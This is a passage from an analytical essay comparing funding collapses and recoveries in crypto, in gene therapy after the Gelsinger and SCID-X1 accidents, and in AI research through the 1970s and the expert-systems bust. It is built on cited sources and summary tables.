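This worked as designed in the latest crash. Miners in China reportedly disconnected 400,000 machines in December 2025, but the network's computing power recovered by the end of the month, according to the asset manager VanEck. In mid-2026, as miners' profits collapsed, the network was heading for one of the largest difficulty cuts in its history, according to Cointelegraph's *VC Roundup*. Mining keeps the bitcoin network running through a crash, but it doesn't pay anyone to build new products.

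Developers were also slow to leave at first. Electric Capital (2019), a venture firm, found that the number of people contributing to public crypto code fell 4% between January 2018 and January 2019, while the market fell more than 80%. The Daily Hodl (2019) reported that a later count showed an 11% fall in the year to June 2019, and that 80% of those who left had been active on ten or fewer days a month. Many contributors worked unpaid or lived on tokens they already had.

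The number of new crypto developers follows the price with a delay. Electric Capital counted 34,039 new developers in 2018, the year after the second price peak, and about 24,000 in 2020. The number rose to 90,330 in 2022, the year after the third peak, and nearly halved in 2023. Total monthly developers fell 24% that year, from 29,611 to 22,411, but those with at least two years' experience increased by a third. Maria Shen of Electric Capital described the developers who left as "tourists" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Open-source developers fled crypto in 2023*).

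The price then recovered, but the casual developers who had left didn't return. The number of developers fell another 7% in 2024, according to Electric Capital, even though bitcoin's price more than doubled that year. *Crypto code commits fall 75% as developers move to AI projects* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a separate weekly count in which active developers fell 56% between early 2025 and March 2026, with many moving to AI. That figure may exaggerate the loss, since more teams now keep their code private, according to *Crypto Developer Activity Drops 75%* (Hoang, 2026). Still, programmers who left crypto in 2019 had no other boom the size of AI's to join.

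### What recovered and what didn't

Critics argue that these recoveries were hollow because the promised uses never arrived. In the 2021 boom, investors paid for games whose players would own their items as tokens, for digital art, and for "Web3", a version of the web built on blockchains. Galaxy lists fading interest in all three among the reasons for the venture slump. Companies that help people trade, invest and lend took about $5.5 billion of the $8.5 billion invested in the last quarter of 2025. Bloomberg's *Crypto Crashes Rattle Venture Capitalists After $19 Billion Haul* (2026) says the industry grew on speculation and struggled to build businesses with lasting revenue.

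Dogecoin, a token that began as a joke, is an extreme example. According to Electric Capital's first report, it went several consecutive months without an active developer around 2018. By May 2021 its price had risen more than a hundredfold, one of the largest price recoveries in crypto.

Supporters of bitcoin can reply that people mainly use it to store wealth, like gold. If so, a higher price is direct evidence that more people are using it. This is a fair defence of bitcoin, but it doesn't cover the games or Web3. Stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of the dollar, are a better counterexample, because people use them for payments and venture investors continue to fund the companies behind them.

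Bitcoin is also a survivor among thousands of tokens, many of which never regained their peaks. A rising token price can save a project only if people still want to buy the token.

### Interest rates, US policy and the four-year cycle

Interest rates explain crypto venture funding better than they explain bitcoin's price. Venture investment surged in 2021, when US rates were near zero, and collapsed after the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022. But bitcoin lost 85% of its value in 2014 and early 2015, when rates were also near zero. In a later crash, it reached its low in November 2022, while the Fed was still raising rates, and it passed its previous record in March 2024, when the Fed's main rate was above 5%.

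US policy probably sped up the third recovery. In January 2024, regulators approved the first US funds that hold bitcoin, and its price rose by almost half over the next two months. Donald Trump, who had promised to support the industry, won the presidential election that November, and bitcoin passed its previous inflation-adjusted peak days later.

Crypto-friendly policy did not prevent the next crash. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set the first federal rules for stablecoins, and the House passed a broader bill, the CLARITY Act. Dowd (2025), in *New regulations are spurring VC dealmaking in crypto*, suggested that clearer rules could bring in much more venture money. Investment jumped in the last quarter of 2025, but bitcoin started to fall in October. The CLARITY Act has since stalled.

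Many traders expect a four-year cycle instead, because the number of new coins that miners earn halves about every four years, and each price peak came 12 to 18 months after a halving. The direct effect on supply is now tiny, as the 2024 halving only reduced bitcoin's yearly supply growth from about 1.7% to 0.8%. The pattern could still continue if enough people trade on it, but Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle*, notes that investors have withdrawn $6.2 billion from bitcoin ETFs, which complicates hopes of a recovery in 2027.

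### The intervals

Venture investment is the main measure for crypto, together with coin offerings in the 2018 collapse. Prices and sums are in constant dollars.

| Measure | Peak | Trough | Full recovery | Time to trough | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investment and coin offerings | 2018 | 2019 or 2020 | 2021 | 1 or 2 years | 3 years |
| Venture investment | 2021 | 2023 | Unfinished | 2 years | More than 5 years |
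| Bitcoin, first crash | November 2013 | January 2015 | February 2017 | 1.1 years | 3.2 years |
| Bitcoin, second crash | December 2017 | December 2018 | December 2020 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Bitcoin, third crash | November 2021 | November 2022 | November 2024 | 1 year | 3 years |
| Bitcoin, fourth crash | October 2025 | December 2026 or later | Unfinished | At least 1.2 years | More than 1.2 years |
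| Monthly active developers | 2022 | 2024 or later | Unfinished | At least 2 years | More than 3 years |

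## Gene therapy after 1999

Gene therapy treats a disease by changing the genes in a patient's cells, usually by adding a working copy of a missing or faulty gene. DNA doesn't enter cells easily on its own, so researchers mostly deliver it with a vector, typically a disabled virus carrying the new gene. Doctors either inject the vector into the body or take cells out, treat them in a laboratory and put them back. The effects of one treatment may last for years.

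Unlike a crypto project, which a rising price can rescue, a gene therapy company has to show that its treatment works in patients. Private investors stayed away from the field for more than a decade after two accidents between 1999 and 2002. Public funding held up much better and paid for much of the research that eventually brought investors back.

### The boom of the 1990s

James Wilson, later a leading gene therapy researcher, began by studying a rare inherited disorder that causes arthritis and self-mutilation. He traced it to a defective enzyme but did not know how to treat it. In 1980, he read in the journal Science that two Stanford biologists had found a way to transplant genes into cells, according to Zimmer's (2013) profile of him in Wired.

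The first human trial, in 1989, tested only whether the technique was feasible and safe. The first attempt to treat an inherited disease followed in 1990, in two girls with an immune deficiency. About five years later, more than 100 trials with nearly 600 patients were under way, according to Kreeger's *Pioneer James Wilson Reflects On Gene Therapy's Hopes, Hype*. *Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) reports that the number of new trials rose from 14 in 1992 to 113 in 1999.

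Few of the early gene therapy patients got better. In the mid-1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending about $200 million a year on gene therapy, and it asked a committee to assess the field. NIH director Harold Varmus was worried about "hyperbolic claims by overly enthusiastic scientists", Strickland reported for BioWorld. The committee recommended more basic research on vectors several years before the first accident.

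### Two accidents

Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, but diet and medication kept it under control. He joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania to help others with the condition, according to Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*. Wilson's team infused an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, into an artery leading to his liver to deliver the missing gene. The virus set off a massive inflammatory reaction, and Gelsinger died on 17 September 1999, four days after the infusion.

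The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had not promptly reported side effects in earlier patients. Wilson also held shares in a company that stood to profit from the research. In January 2000 the FDA stopped the trial, and several other trials also stopped. The United States tightened its supervision of gene therapy trials that year, and Europe followed in 2001.

The second accident happened in the trial that had given the field its first clear success. In 2000, researchers in France reported that they had treated children with SCID-X1, an inherited disorder that leaves them with almost no immune system. They removed stem cells from the children's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add the missing gene, and returned the cells. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's chromosomes, so the cell's descendants inherit them, but researchers could not control where the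 genes landed. In some cells they landed near the gene LMO2 and switched it on, which made the cells multiply out of control. By the end of 2002, two of the ten children had developed an illness like leukaemia.

In January 2003 the FDA halted all US trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. It eased the ban that April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. More cases of leukaemia appeared later. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* reports a total of five children with the disease, and a sixth who developed it about fifteen years afterwards.

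The two accidents were more worrying because they had different biological causes. Retroviruses and adenoviruses were the two most common vectors, used in 28% and 26% of all trials up to January 2004, so more than half of trials had relied on a type of virus that had now seriously harmed someone.

### Companies withdrew while public funding held up

New gene therapy trials fell from 113 in 1999 to 96 in 2001, 76 in 2002 and 53 in 2003. Gelsinger's death alone had a fairly small effect on the count, which was only 15% below its peak in 2001. In Britain, the number of trials tripled in 2000, according to Clinica's *GTAC (Gene Therapy Advisory Committee) reports state of UK gene therapy R&D*.

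The drop to 53 probably exaggerates the slump. Edelstein and colleagues' yearly counts add up to 790, but their database held 918 trials, so the yearly figures omit more than 120. Later editions revised the counts upward, and the true fall may have been less than a third. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017), using a later edition, reports that trial starts passed their 1999 level of 117 in 2008, when there were 120. They dipped again from 2009 to 2012, then reached 163 in 2015.

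NIH spent about $410 million on gene therapy research in 2003, roughly twice as much as in the mid-1990s, and planned small increases for the next two years. Congress was doubling the agency's total budget between 1998 and 2003, according to The Scientist's *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum*, and gene therapy shared in the growth. In late 2000, a year after Gelsinger's death, a research centre in Seattle announced two grants worth more than $18.1 million, according to the University of Washington's *UW receives $12.83 million for gene therapy research* (2000).

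*Gene Therapy Leaves a Vicious Cycle* describes a sharp decline in grants to individual investigators for basic research and vector production, which these totals don't show. The totals and the paper could both be right if money moved toward large centres, or if NIH counted a lot of loosely related genetics research as gene therapy.

Companies rarely publish what they spend on a single technology, so Kapoor and Klueter (*Progress and setbacks*, 2020) used patents as a proxy. They compared patenting by about 1,300 organisations in 2003–2005 with the five years before. Their estimates, adjusted for differences between organisations, imply that patenting fell by about 29% at biotechnology start-ups and 23% at established drug companies, but rose by about 15% at universities and other public research bodies.

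Publicly listed companies cut back most, while the change at privately financed companies was too small to distinguish from chance. Patenting also fell further in countries where investors can easily move their money. Merck and Pfizer shrank or sold their gene therapy units. The dot-com crash is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline, because patenting of antibody drugs, which relied on similar investors, did not fall in the same years.

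Gene therapy companies raised a little over $4.3 billion between the 1980s and the early 2010s. That averages less than $200 million a year, under half of what NIH spent on gene therapy in 2003. The total leaves out what large drug companies spent in their own laboratories, but NIH was probably the biggest single funder. Private finance for gene therapy collapsed after 1999, but NIH spending did not.

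### Safer viruses

The FDA barred Wilson from leading human trials for years, but he kept his laboratory. According to National Geographic, he spent the fourteen years after Gelsinger's death looking for better delivery viruses. His group found many new types of adeno-associated virus (AAV) in tissue from monkeys and people. Despite the name, AAV is a different virus from the one that killed Gelsinger. It causes no known disease, usually provokes a weaker immune response, and mostly stays outside the chromosomes. Different types of AAV reach different organs, so having more types let researchers target more diseases.

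For blood stem cells, researchers switched to lentiviruses, a group that includes HIV. Lentiviruses also insert genes into chromosomes, but researchers removed the viral sequences most likely to switch on neighbouring genes.

The new vectors spread slowly. By January 2004, only 19 of 918 trials had used AAV. By 2015, 155 of 2,335 had, so AAV accounted for about a tenth of the trials added in between.

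Much of the money came from funders that didn't need a quick profit. NIH supported university laboratories and shared facilities for making and testing vectors. Telethon, an Italian charity, paid for work on the immune deficiency that doctors had first tried to treat with gene therapy in 1990, which led to an approved therapy, Strimvelis. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia supported research on inherited blindness, then put $50 million into a company, Spark Therapeutics, to develop the treatment. Some corporate money came too, including from GlaxoSmithKline, which sponsored part of Wilson's search for new viruses. Moran (2015) wrote in *Risks abated, not gone as VCs dive back into cell, gene therapies* that by the time venture capital returned, the field had been through years of "painstaking research, largely conducted in academic labs".

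### The return of investors

In 2012 European regulators approved Glybera, an AAV treatment for a rare disorder that prevents people from breaking down fat in the blood. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the approval was the turning point for investors. But the treatment cost about €1.1 million per patient, and the French health authority declined to recommend it because the benefit was too small. Its maker let the approval lapse in 2017 because of the cost of manufacturing and follow-up trials, according to *Nucleic Acid–Based Therapeutics in Orphan Neurological Disorders*.

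Trial results were probably more persuasive. In 2008 researchers reported that an AAV treatment had improved the sight of people with an inherited form of blindness, and in 2011 another team reported success against haemophilia B. Venture capital firms began backing gene therapy start-ups again around 2012, according to *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?*.

Investors put almost $6 billion into gene therapy in the 18 months to July 2015, more than gene therapy companies had raised in the previous three decades, according to BioCentury's *Gene therapy's coming of age* (2015). Most of the experts BioCentury asked credited better vectors, but some thought the real catalyst was excitement about gene editing and about CAR-T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack cancer. Low interest rates and a boom in biotechnology shares also helped.

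The number of gene therapies in development grew by 37% between 2014 and 2015 and by 47% the next year, according to Scrip's *Gene Therapies*. In December 2017 the FDA approved Luxturna, Spark's treatment for inherited blindness and the first US gene therapy for an inherited disease. Large drug companies then bought gene therapy developers. Novartis paid $8.7 billion for AveXis in 2018, and Roche agreed to pay $4.3 billion for Spark, according to the consultancy BCG.

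### Did the accidents or the immature technology set the length?

Wilson later blamed immature science. His 2009 essay in Science, "A History Lesson for Stem Cells", urged stem cell researchers not to rush into human testing as he and his colleagues had, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Looking back, years after Penn gene-therapy death* (2009). BioEdge's *Will stem cells follow gene therapy into the wilderness?* quotes him as hearing "haunting echoes" of gene therapy's early days in the enthusiasm for stem cells. He told Scientific American, "We were drawn into the simplicity of the concept ..."

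McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, describe a way to measure whether a technology is mature enough to produce medicines. They add up all the papers published on it by each year and plot the logarithm of that running total, so that growth at a steady percentage appears as a straight line. The plot tends to form an S, which starts flat, becomes steep and then flattens again. They fit a logistic curve to it and read off two dates:

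- **The initiation point** is where the curve bends upward most sharply, as rapid growth begins. On a logistic curve, this is 21% of the way from bottom to top.
- **The established point** is where it bends downward most sharply, as rapid growth ends. This is 79% of the way up.

McNamee and colleagues applied the method to drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014. For the 102 drugs whose research fitted the curve, the median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point and 36 years to approval. None were approved before the established point. Drugs that entered trials before that point spent an average of 11.5 years in trials, compared with 8.5 years for those that entered later.

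In earlier work on gene therapy, Ledley's group treated each delivery method as a separate technology with its own maturity curve. All the development programmes that started early on these curves failed. Yet investors had put most of their money into the youngest methods and tended to invest less as a method matured. The group concluded that this may have stalled commercialisation, because companies spent their money on products before the delivery methods were ready and had trouble raising more once they were.

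The model is better at describing the delay than proving its cause, as McNamee and colleagues acknowledge. The number of papers also depends on funding. If an accident drives researchers out of a field, fewer papers are published, and the curve may flatten for reasons that have little to do with maturity. The established point is also hard to locate until growth has already slowed, which makes it less useful to an investor deciding whether to wait.

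Antibody drugs also had a run of failures, from 1989 to 1992, when 15 of 16 leading candidates failed in trials and one approved drug left the European market because of unexpected deaths. Kapoor and Klueter estimate that antibody patenting then fell by 24%, more than twice the 11% fall for gene therapy across all organisations. But the field recovered within a few years because a better version of the technology was almost ready. The new antibodies contained more human and less mouse protein, so the immune system tolerated them better. One of these drugs succeeded in trials in 1993 and won approval in 1994.

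Gene therapy had no such replacement in 1999. The FDA's ban on retroviral trials lasted about three months, far too short to explain a slump of more than a decade. Later deaths did much less damage. In 2020 two young boys died in a trial for a rare muscle disorder, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Gigantic leaps forward* (2020). But by then the FDA had approved five gene therapies, and investment reached a record the following year.

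The accidents probably determined when private funding collapsed, and the collapse lasted as long as it did mostly because safer vectors took time to develop. The accidents may have delayed that work somewhat by driving out companies that could have helped with it, but they also revealed dangers that researchers had to fix before the treatments could be widely used.

### The second contraction

Gene therapy was attracting record investment in April 2021, according to *Gene therapy continues to attract investors* (Winter, 2021). Industry tallies, which include cell therapies, put the 2021 total at about $23 billion. Investment fell to about $12 billion in 2023, a drop of more than half after adjusting for inflation, then rose to about $15 billion in 2024.

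This time companies had treatments that worked but struggled to sell them. bluebird bio had three FDA-approved gene therapies and had once been worth $10 billion. In 2025 it sold itself to private equity firms for around $30 million, according to *What's going on with gene therapies?*. That February, Pfizer dropped Beqvez, its approved treatment for haemophilia B, citing "limited patient and physician interest". Shares in the gene-editing companies Editas and Beam fell 90% from their 2021 highs.

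Companies stopped selling some approved treatments. According to *Clinical hematopoietic stem cell-based gene therapy*, bluebird withdrew two of its therapies from Europe after failing to agree with health systems on payment, and Orchard Therapeutics gave up Strimvelis because so few patients used it. Telethon, the charity that had funded the original research, took over Strimvelis in 2023.

A one-time treatment for a rare disease is hard to sell. Suppose 1,000 people have a disease and 50 more are born with it each year. A company that treats all the existing patients within two years will sell more than 500 treatments a year at first, then only 50. It has to recover its costs quickly, so it charges a very high price, which insurers and health services are reluctant to pay. Rising interest rates after 2021 also made investors less willing to wait for profits and hurt the whole biotechnology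 industry.

Gene therapy funding had already been below its peak for more than three years when patient deaths made matters worse in 2025. Two teenage boys died of liver failure that year after receiving Elevidys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and its maker, Sarepta, briefly stopped shipping it. By June 2025 the field had lost Wall Street's support, even though drug companies had spent $22 billion buying gene therapy companies, according to *Gene Therapy Has Lost Support on Wall Street* (Nathan-Kazis, 2025).

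Clinical research kept growing for at least the first part of the contraction. AJMC's *An Updated Snapshot of Gene Therapy Clinical Trials Worldwide* (2024) reports that the worldwide total had reached 3,900 trials by March 2023. That implies more than 200 new trials a year since 2015, although many of them began before investment fell.

### The intervals

NIH funding is the main measure of the slump after 1999, and the available totals show no collapse. The collapse in private funding can be dated only roughly, because there are no yearly figures for the late 1990s. Private investment in 2014 and 2015 ran at about $4 billion a year, about two-thirds of everything gene therapy companies had previously raised, adjusted for inflation. Probably no year in the 1990s matched that, so private funding had almost certainly recovered by 2015.

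Private investment is the main measure for the second contraction. Sums are in constant dollars.

| Measure | Peak | Trough | Full recovery | Time to trough | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH funding | No collapse found | – | – | – | – |
| Private investment, first collapse | 1999 or 2000 | Unknown | Between 2012 and 2015 | Unknown | 12 to 16 years |
| New clinical trials | 1999 | 2003 | 2008 | 4 years | 9 years |
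| Private investment, second collapse | 2021 | 2023 or later | Unfinished | At least 2 years | At least 4 years |

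## AI in the 1970s and after the expert-systems boom

Gene therapy had a dependable public funder in NIH, whereas artificial intelligence relied mainly on one US defence agency in its first decades, and that agency's priorities changed several times. Histories of AI usually describe two winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. The evidence for the first is weak, but the second was real and by some measures lasted about 25 years rather than six.

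### The setbacks of 1966 to 1975

ARPA, the US defense research agency renamed DARPA in 1972, opened its computing office in 1962. The office gave large sums to AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, with no competitive review and few conditions. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. He thinks AI was vulnerable because the work was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers and had not yet produced anything other sponsors wanted to buy.

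Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee working for the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA, published a damning report on the field's progress. All US government support for machine translation ended that year, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of DARPA's work on AI. Early researchers had hoped to translate using only a dictionary and the grammar of the two languages, but choosing the right meaning of a word often takes knowledge of the world. The rest of AI was doing well at the time, and many histories call the mid-1960s its golden age.

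In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from supporting basic research without a direct military use. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, the year of the Lighthill report in Britain. The 1969 date means DARPA was already under pressure more than three years before Lighthill's criticisms.

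Some of the change was only in how DARPA described its AI work. Larry Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office at the time, recalled that his staff rewrote their AI submissions to Congress to stress the work's possible impact instead of the theory.

Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, wrote the Lighthill report. He approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he opposed funding for researchers who wanted to combine the two into a science of machine intelligence. According to Haigh, Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh.

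It is unclear how much the report affected other countries. Haigh doubts that an attack on one laboratory could have set off an international collapse. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how the report influenced funding in the United States. The Defense Department set up a panel that raised some of the same questions, and DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt laboratories that had specialised in it, such as SRI in California.

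George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, was tougher on AI than his predecessors had been. Before approving any project, he asked what was new about it, how its staff would measure success and when he could check on their progress. AI researchers told him they were too busy to write proposals, and Heilmeier complained that they wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He also cancelled the planned second phase of a speech recognition programme that had cost $3 million a year.

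### Did AI funding collapse in the 1970s?

In the standard account, these setbacks amount to an AI winter. *A brief history of AI* (2021) dates the winter from major funding cuts in the late 1960s until the 1980s, but Haigh argues that this winter never happened.

His best evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a US-based computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter, it had 3,500. Membership grew by about 23% annually after the report, up from 19% annually between 1969 and 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print through the 1970s.

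Haigh suggests that people remember an AI winter because a few elite laboratories went through one. Researchers from those laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so people came to take their experience as the whole field's.

A field can gain members while its grants shrink, though, because joining an interest group costs much less than running a laboratory. The number of new crypto developers, for example, can keep rising for a year after crypto prices peak.

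Neither Roland and Shiman nor the National Research Council gives yearly totals for AI funding in the 1970s, either for DARPA or for NSF, which took on more of the basic research that the military gave up. In constant dollars, DARPA's total budget fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and was still below its 1970 level in 1979. Federal funding for mathematics and computer science stagnated from the late 1960s and didn't return to its 1967 level until 1982 or 1983. But the National Research Council concluded that DARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "diminish much" when the agency began asking for more reports and results.

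The type of research DARPA paid for changed more clearly. At the start of the decade, about 60% of its computing office's money went to basic research and 40% to applied research. Under Heilmeier, these shares roughly reversed. If the office's total budget had kept up with inflation, that switch would have cut funding for basic research by a third and raised funding for applied research by half. But Heilmeier held the total flat while prices rose quickly, so basic research probably lost more than a third of its funding in real terms.

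These shares cover all of the office's computing research, including the network that became the internet, so they don't prove that basic AI research fell by the same amount. But they suggest that both sides could be right, since a theorist at MIT may have experienced a funding collapse that the field as a whole did not.

AI funding is more likely to have collapsed in Britain than in the United States. Many accounts say that British government support for AI collapsed after Lighthill's report, and large-scale funding returned only with the Alvey programme in 1983. Without yearly figures, we can't tell how far British funding fell. The available evidence doesn't show that total AI funding in the United States, which dominated the field, fell by a third during the 1970s.

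### Expert systems

The next boom came from expert systems, programs that give advice on a narrow subject by applying rules taken from human specialists. Their two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds facts and "if–then" rules, and an inference engine, which selects which rules to apply.

Suppose a computer maker wants a program to check its customers' orders. One rule might be "if the order includes a disk drive and the cabinet is full, then add a second cabinet", and another "if there are two cabinets, then add a connecting cable". In forward chaining, the engine starts from the order and applies rules until nothing more follows. It can also start from a possible conclusion, such as "this order is complete", and work backwards to see whether the facts support it. Because the engine is separate from the rules, a company could in theory buy a shell, which is an engine with an empty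 knowledge base, and add rules for its own business.

Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford led the development of the first expert system, DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. A later Stanford program, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections. Feigenbaum argued that a program's success depended mostly on how much expert knowledge it contained, and that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional.

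Writing those rules was slow. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed the experts, drafted rules and ran the program on test cases. They then traced each mistake to the rules behind it and asked the experts for corrections. MYCIN took twenty person-years to reach 475 rules, or about two rules per person per month.

The most famous success was XCON, which Carnegie Mellon delivered to the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1980. It checked orders for DEC's computers and worked out how to assemble them. DEC estimated that XCON was saving it $40 million a year by the mid-1980s. Companies rushed to copy it, and start-ups formed to sell them software, advice and machines. Estimates of the investment in 1985 are typically around $1 billion, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares this boom with the current one in language models.

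Governments joined in because they feared competition from Japan. In the early 1980s Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a plan to build a new kind of computer suited to AI. Feigenbaum warned that the United States could lose the computer industry as it had lost televisions and motorcycles. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme, committing $1 billion over ten years. It promised the armed forces a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

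At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, every start-up went under and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people were already calling this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He thought it was unlikely, but much of it happened within a few years.

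### Why the market failed

Expert systems turned out to be expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh's later article in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. The systems' rules went out of date as a company's products, prices and suppliers changed, and the programs couldn't learn new ones. Companies had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but then had to hire specialists, who were also scarce, to keep it up to date.

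DEC could probably afford the 59 people. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the savings DEC claimed. But few companies had a task that was so valuable and so easy to write down as rules. As Senator points out, even a perfect diagnosis program would have saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is a small part of their work.

The systems were also brittle, failing badly on cases just outside their rules. They lacked the common sense that usually lets a human expert notice when a case is strange, and they handled missing or uncertain information poorly.

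Most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge, so customers who bought an empty shell still had most of the work to do. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two start-ups with close ties to Feigenbaum, won DARPA contracts to develop more powerful shells. Teknowledge's product, ABE, arrived late and without some of the planned features. General Motors, one of the company's main investors, wanted software in the common programming language C, but ABE was written in Lisp. Under the DARPA contract, Teknowledge couldn't spend the money on translating it.

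Lisp was the main language of AI research, but ordinary computers ran it slowly, so companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. built expensive workstations with processors designed for it. These Lisp machines also had excellent programming tools, and for a few years serious AI developers wanted one.

General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo then overtook Lisp machines. The workstations ran Unix and sold to engineers of every kind, so their makers could spread the cost of each new design over many more customers. A Lisp machine company had to pay for its own chips, software and tools out of sales to a small market. Once a cheaper Sun workstation could run Lisp well enough, customers had little reason to buy a Lisp machine, and the market collapsed in the late 1980s.

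Lisp machines were of little use after the expert-systems boom because the next generation of cheap workstations could do nearly everything they did. Fibre-optic cable from the dot-com boom, by contrast, could carry any kind of traffic, so new owners found other uses for it.

The success of relational databases suggests that the problem with expert systems was more than general disappointment with software. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began as an ambitious research idea in the 1970s, and university-linked start-ups also sold them, but they became standard in almost every large company. According to Haigh, expert systems fared worse because most companies struggled to develop the skills to use them well.

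The technology survived on a smaller scale. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, and many businesses kept using rules under the name "business logic". The National Research Council cites estimates that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were still in use in the late 1990s, and that the North American market for them was worth about $250 million a year.

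James Hendler, an AI researcher, partly blamed his colleagues for the AI winter of the 1980s. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises his argument that academics "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, in favour of topics where they had made less progress. He also thought the US funding cuts of the 1970s helped cause that winter. If so, the cuts did lasting damage even though they may have been too small to count as a collapse.

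### How DARPA wound down Strategic Computing

Strategic Computing's budget fell short of the plan well before DARPA lost confidence in AI. The agency had intended to spend $95 million in 1985 and $150 million a year after that. It spent $68 million in 1985, partly because it transferred some projects to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. In December 1985 Reagan signed a law that forced automatic cuts across the government to reduce the deficit. DARPA's leaders protected weapons projects and made much of their share of the cuts in computing. Strategic Computing had only $104 million available in 1986 and about the same in 1987.

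The programme's budget then rose to $132 million in 1988, its highest level, but AI did not benefit. In September 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, had taken over DARPA's computing office. He believed that AI was possible in principle but lacked the ideas and computing power it needed, and that more spending would not produce them. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. He argued that DARPA should wait, like a surfer, for a technology that was already moving. He thought this technology was parallel computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once.

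Schwartz toured the laboratories and made the researchers defend their funding, at one meeting in fifteen minutes or less. DARPA's computing office spent $47 million on AI and robotics in 1987 and less than $31 million in 1989. That is a fall of about 40% after inflation, enough to count as a funding collapse.

The cuts were selective. DARPA dropped the self-driving vehicle and planned to reduce expert systems research from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. But Schwartz increased funding for speech recognition, which was making measurable progress, and for a smaller self-driving vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon. He also started a programme on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. A battle-planning system kept its support partly because the army wanted it.

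DARPA restored much of its basic AI funding for 1991, but Strategic Computing faded away. The agency published no annual reports on the programme after 1988, moved its computer hardware projects to a new programme in high-performance computing, and dropped Strategic Computing from the budget in 1993. Many researchers who built computers kept their funding, but AI was no longer the programme's main goal.

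DARPA's cuts don't prove that all federal AI funding collapsed. The National Research Council's figures, in millions of current dollars, show where the money came from:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI research, DARPA | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Basic AI research, other defence | 10.5 | 12.5 | 17 | 15 | 15 |
| Basic AI research, civilian agencies | 12 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |
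| All AI research, without Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| All AI research, with Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |

In 1988 DARPA cut basic AI research by $8 million, but the civilian agencies, including NSF, increased theirs by $8.5 million. The table stops before Schwartz's deepest cuts, so it can't show whether other agencies kept offsetting them. The last row also overstates AI funding because it seems to include all of Strategic Computing. The programme adds $116 million to the 1986 total, which was its entire budget that year, and much of that money paid for parallel computers and chips.

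It is also hard to say when DARPA's AI funding fully recovered, because the agency kept changing its budget categories. The $47 million of 1987 was worth about $63 million in 1995, when DARPA spent roughly $60 million on its Intelligent Systems and Software programme. That programme also covered general software and manufacturing, while some AI projects were in other parts of the budget, so the apparent recovery after about eight years is uncertain. DARPA's budget for basic information science, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

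### When did the winter end?

The usual end date of 1993 is strange because Strategic Computing disappeared from DARPA's budget that year. Senator puts the end in the mid-1990s. Haigh calls the period "a two-decade slump".

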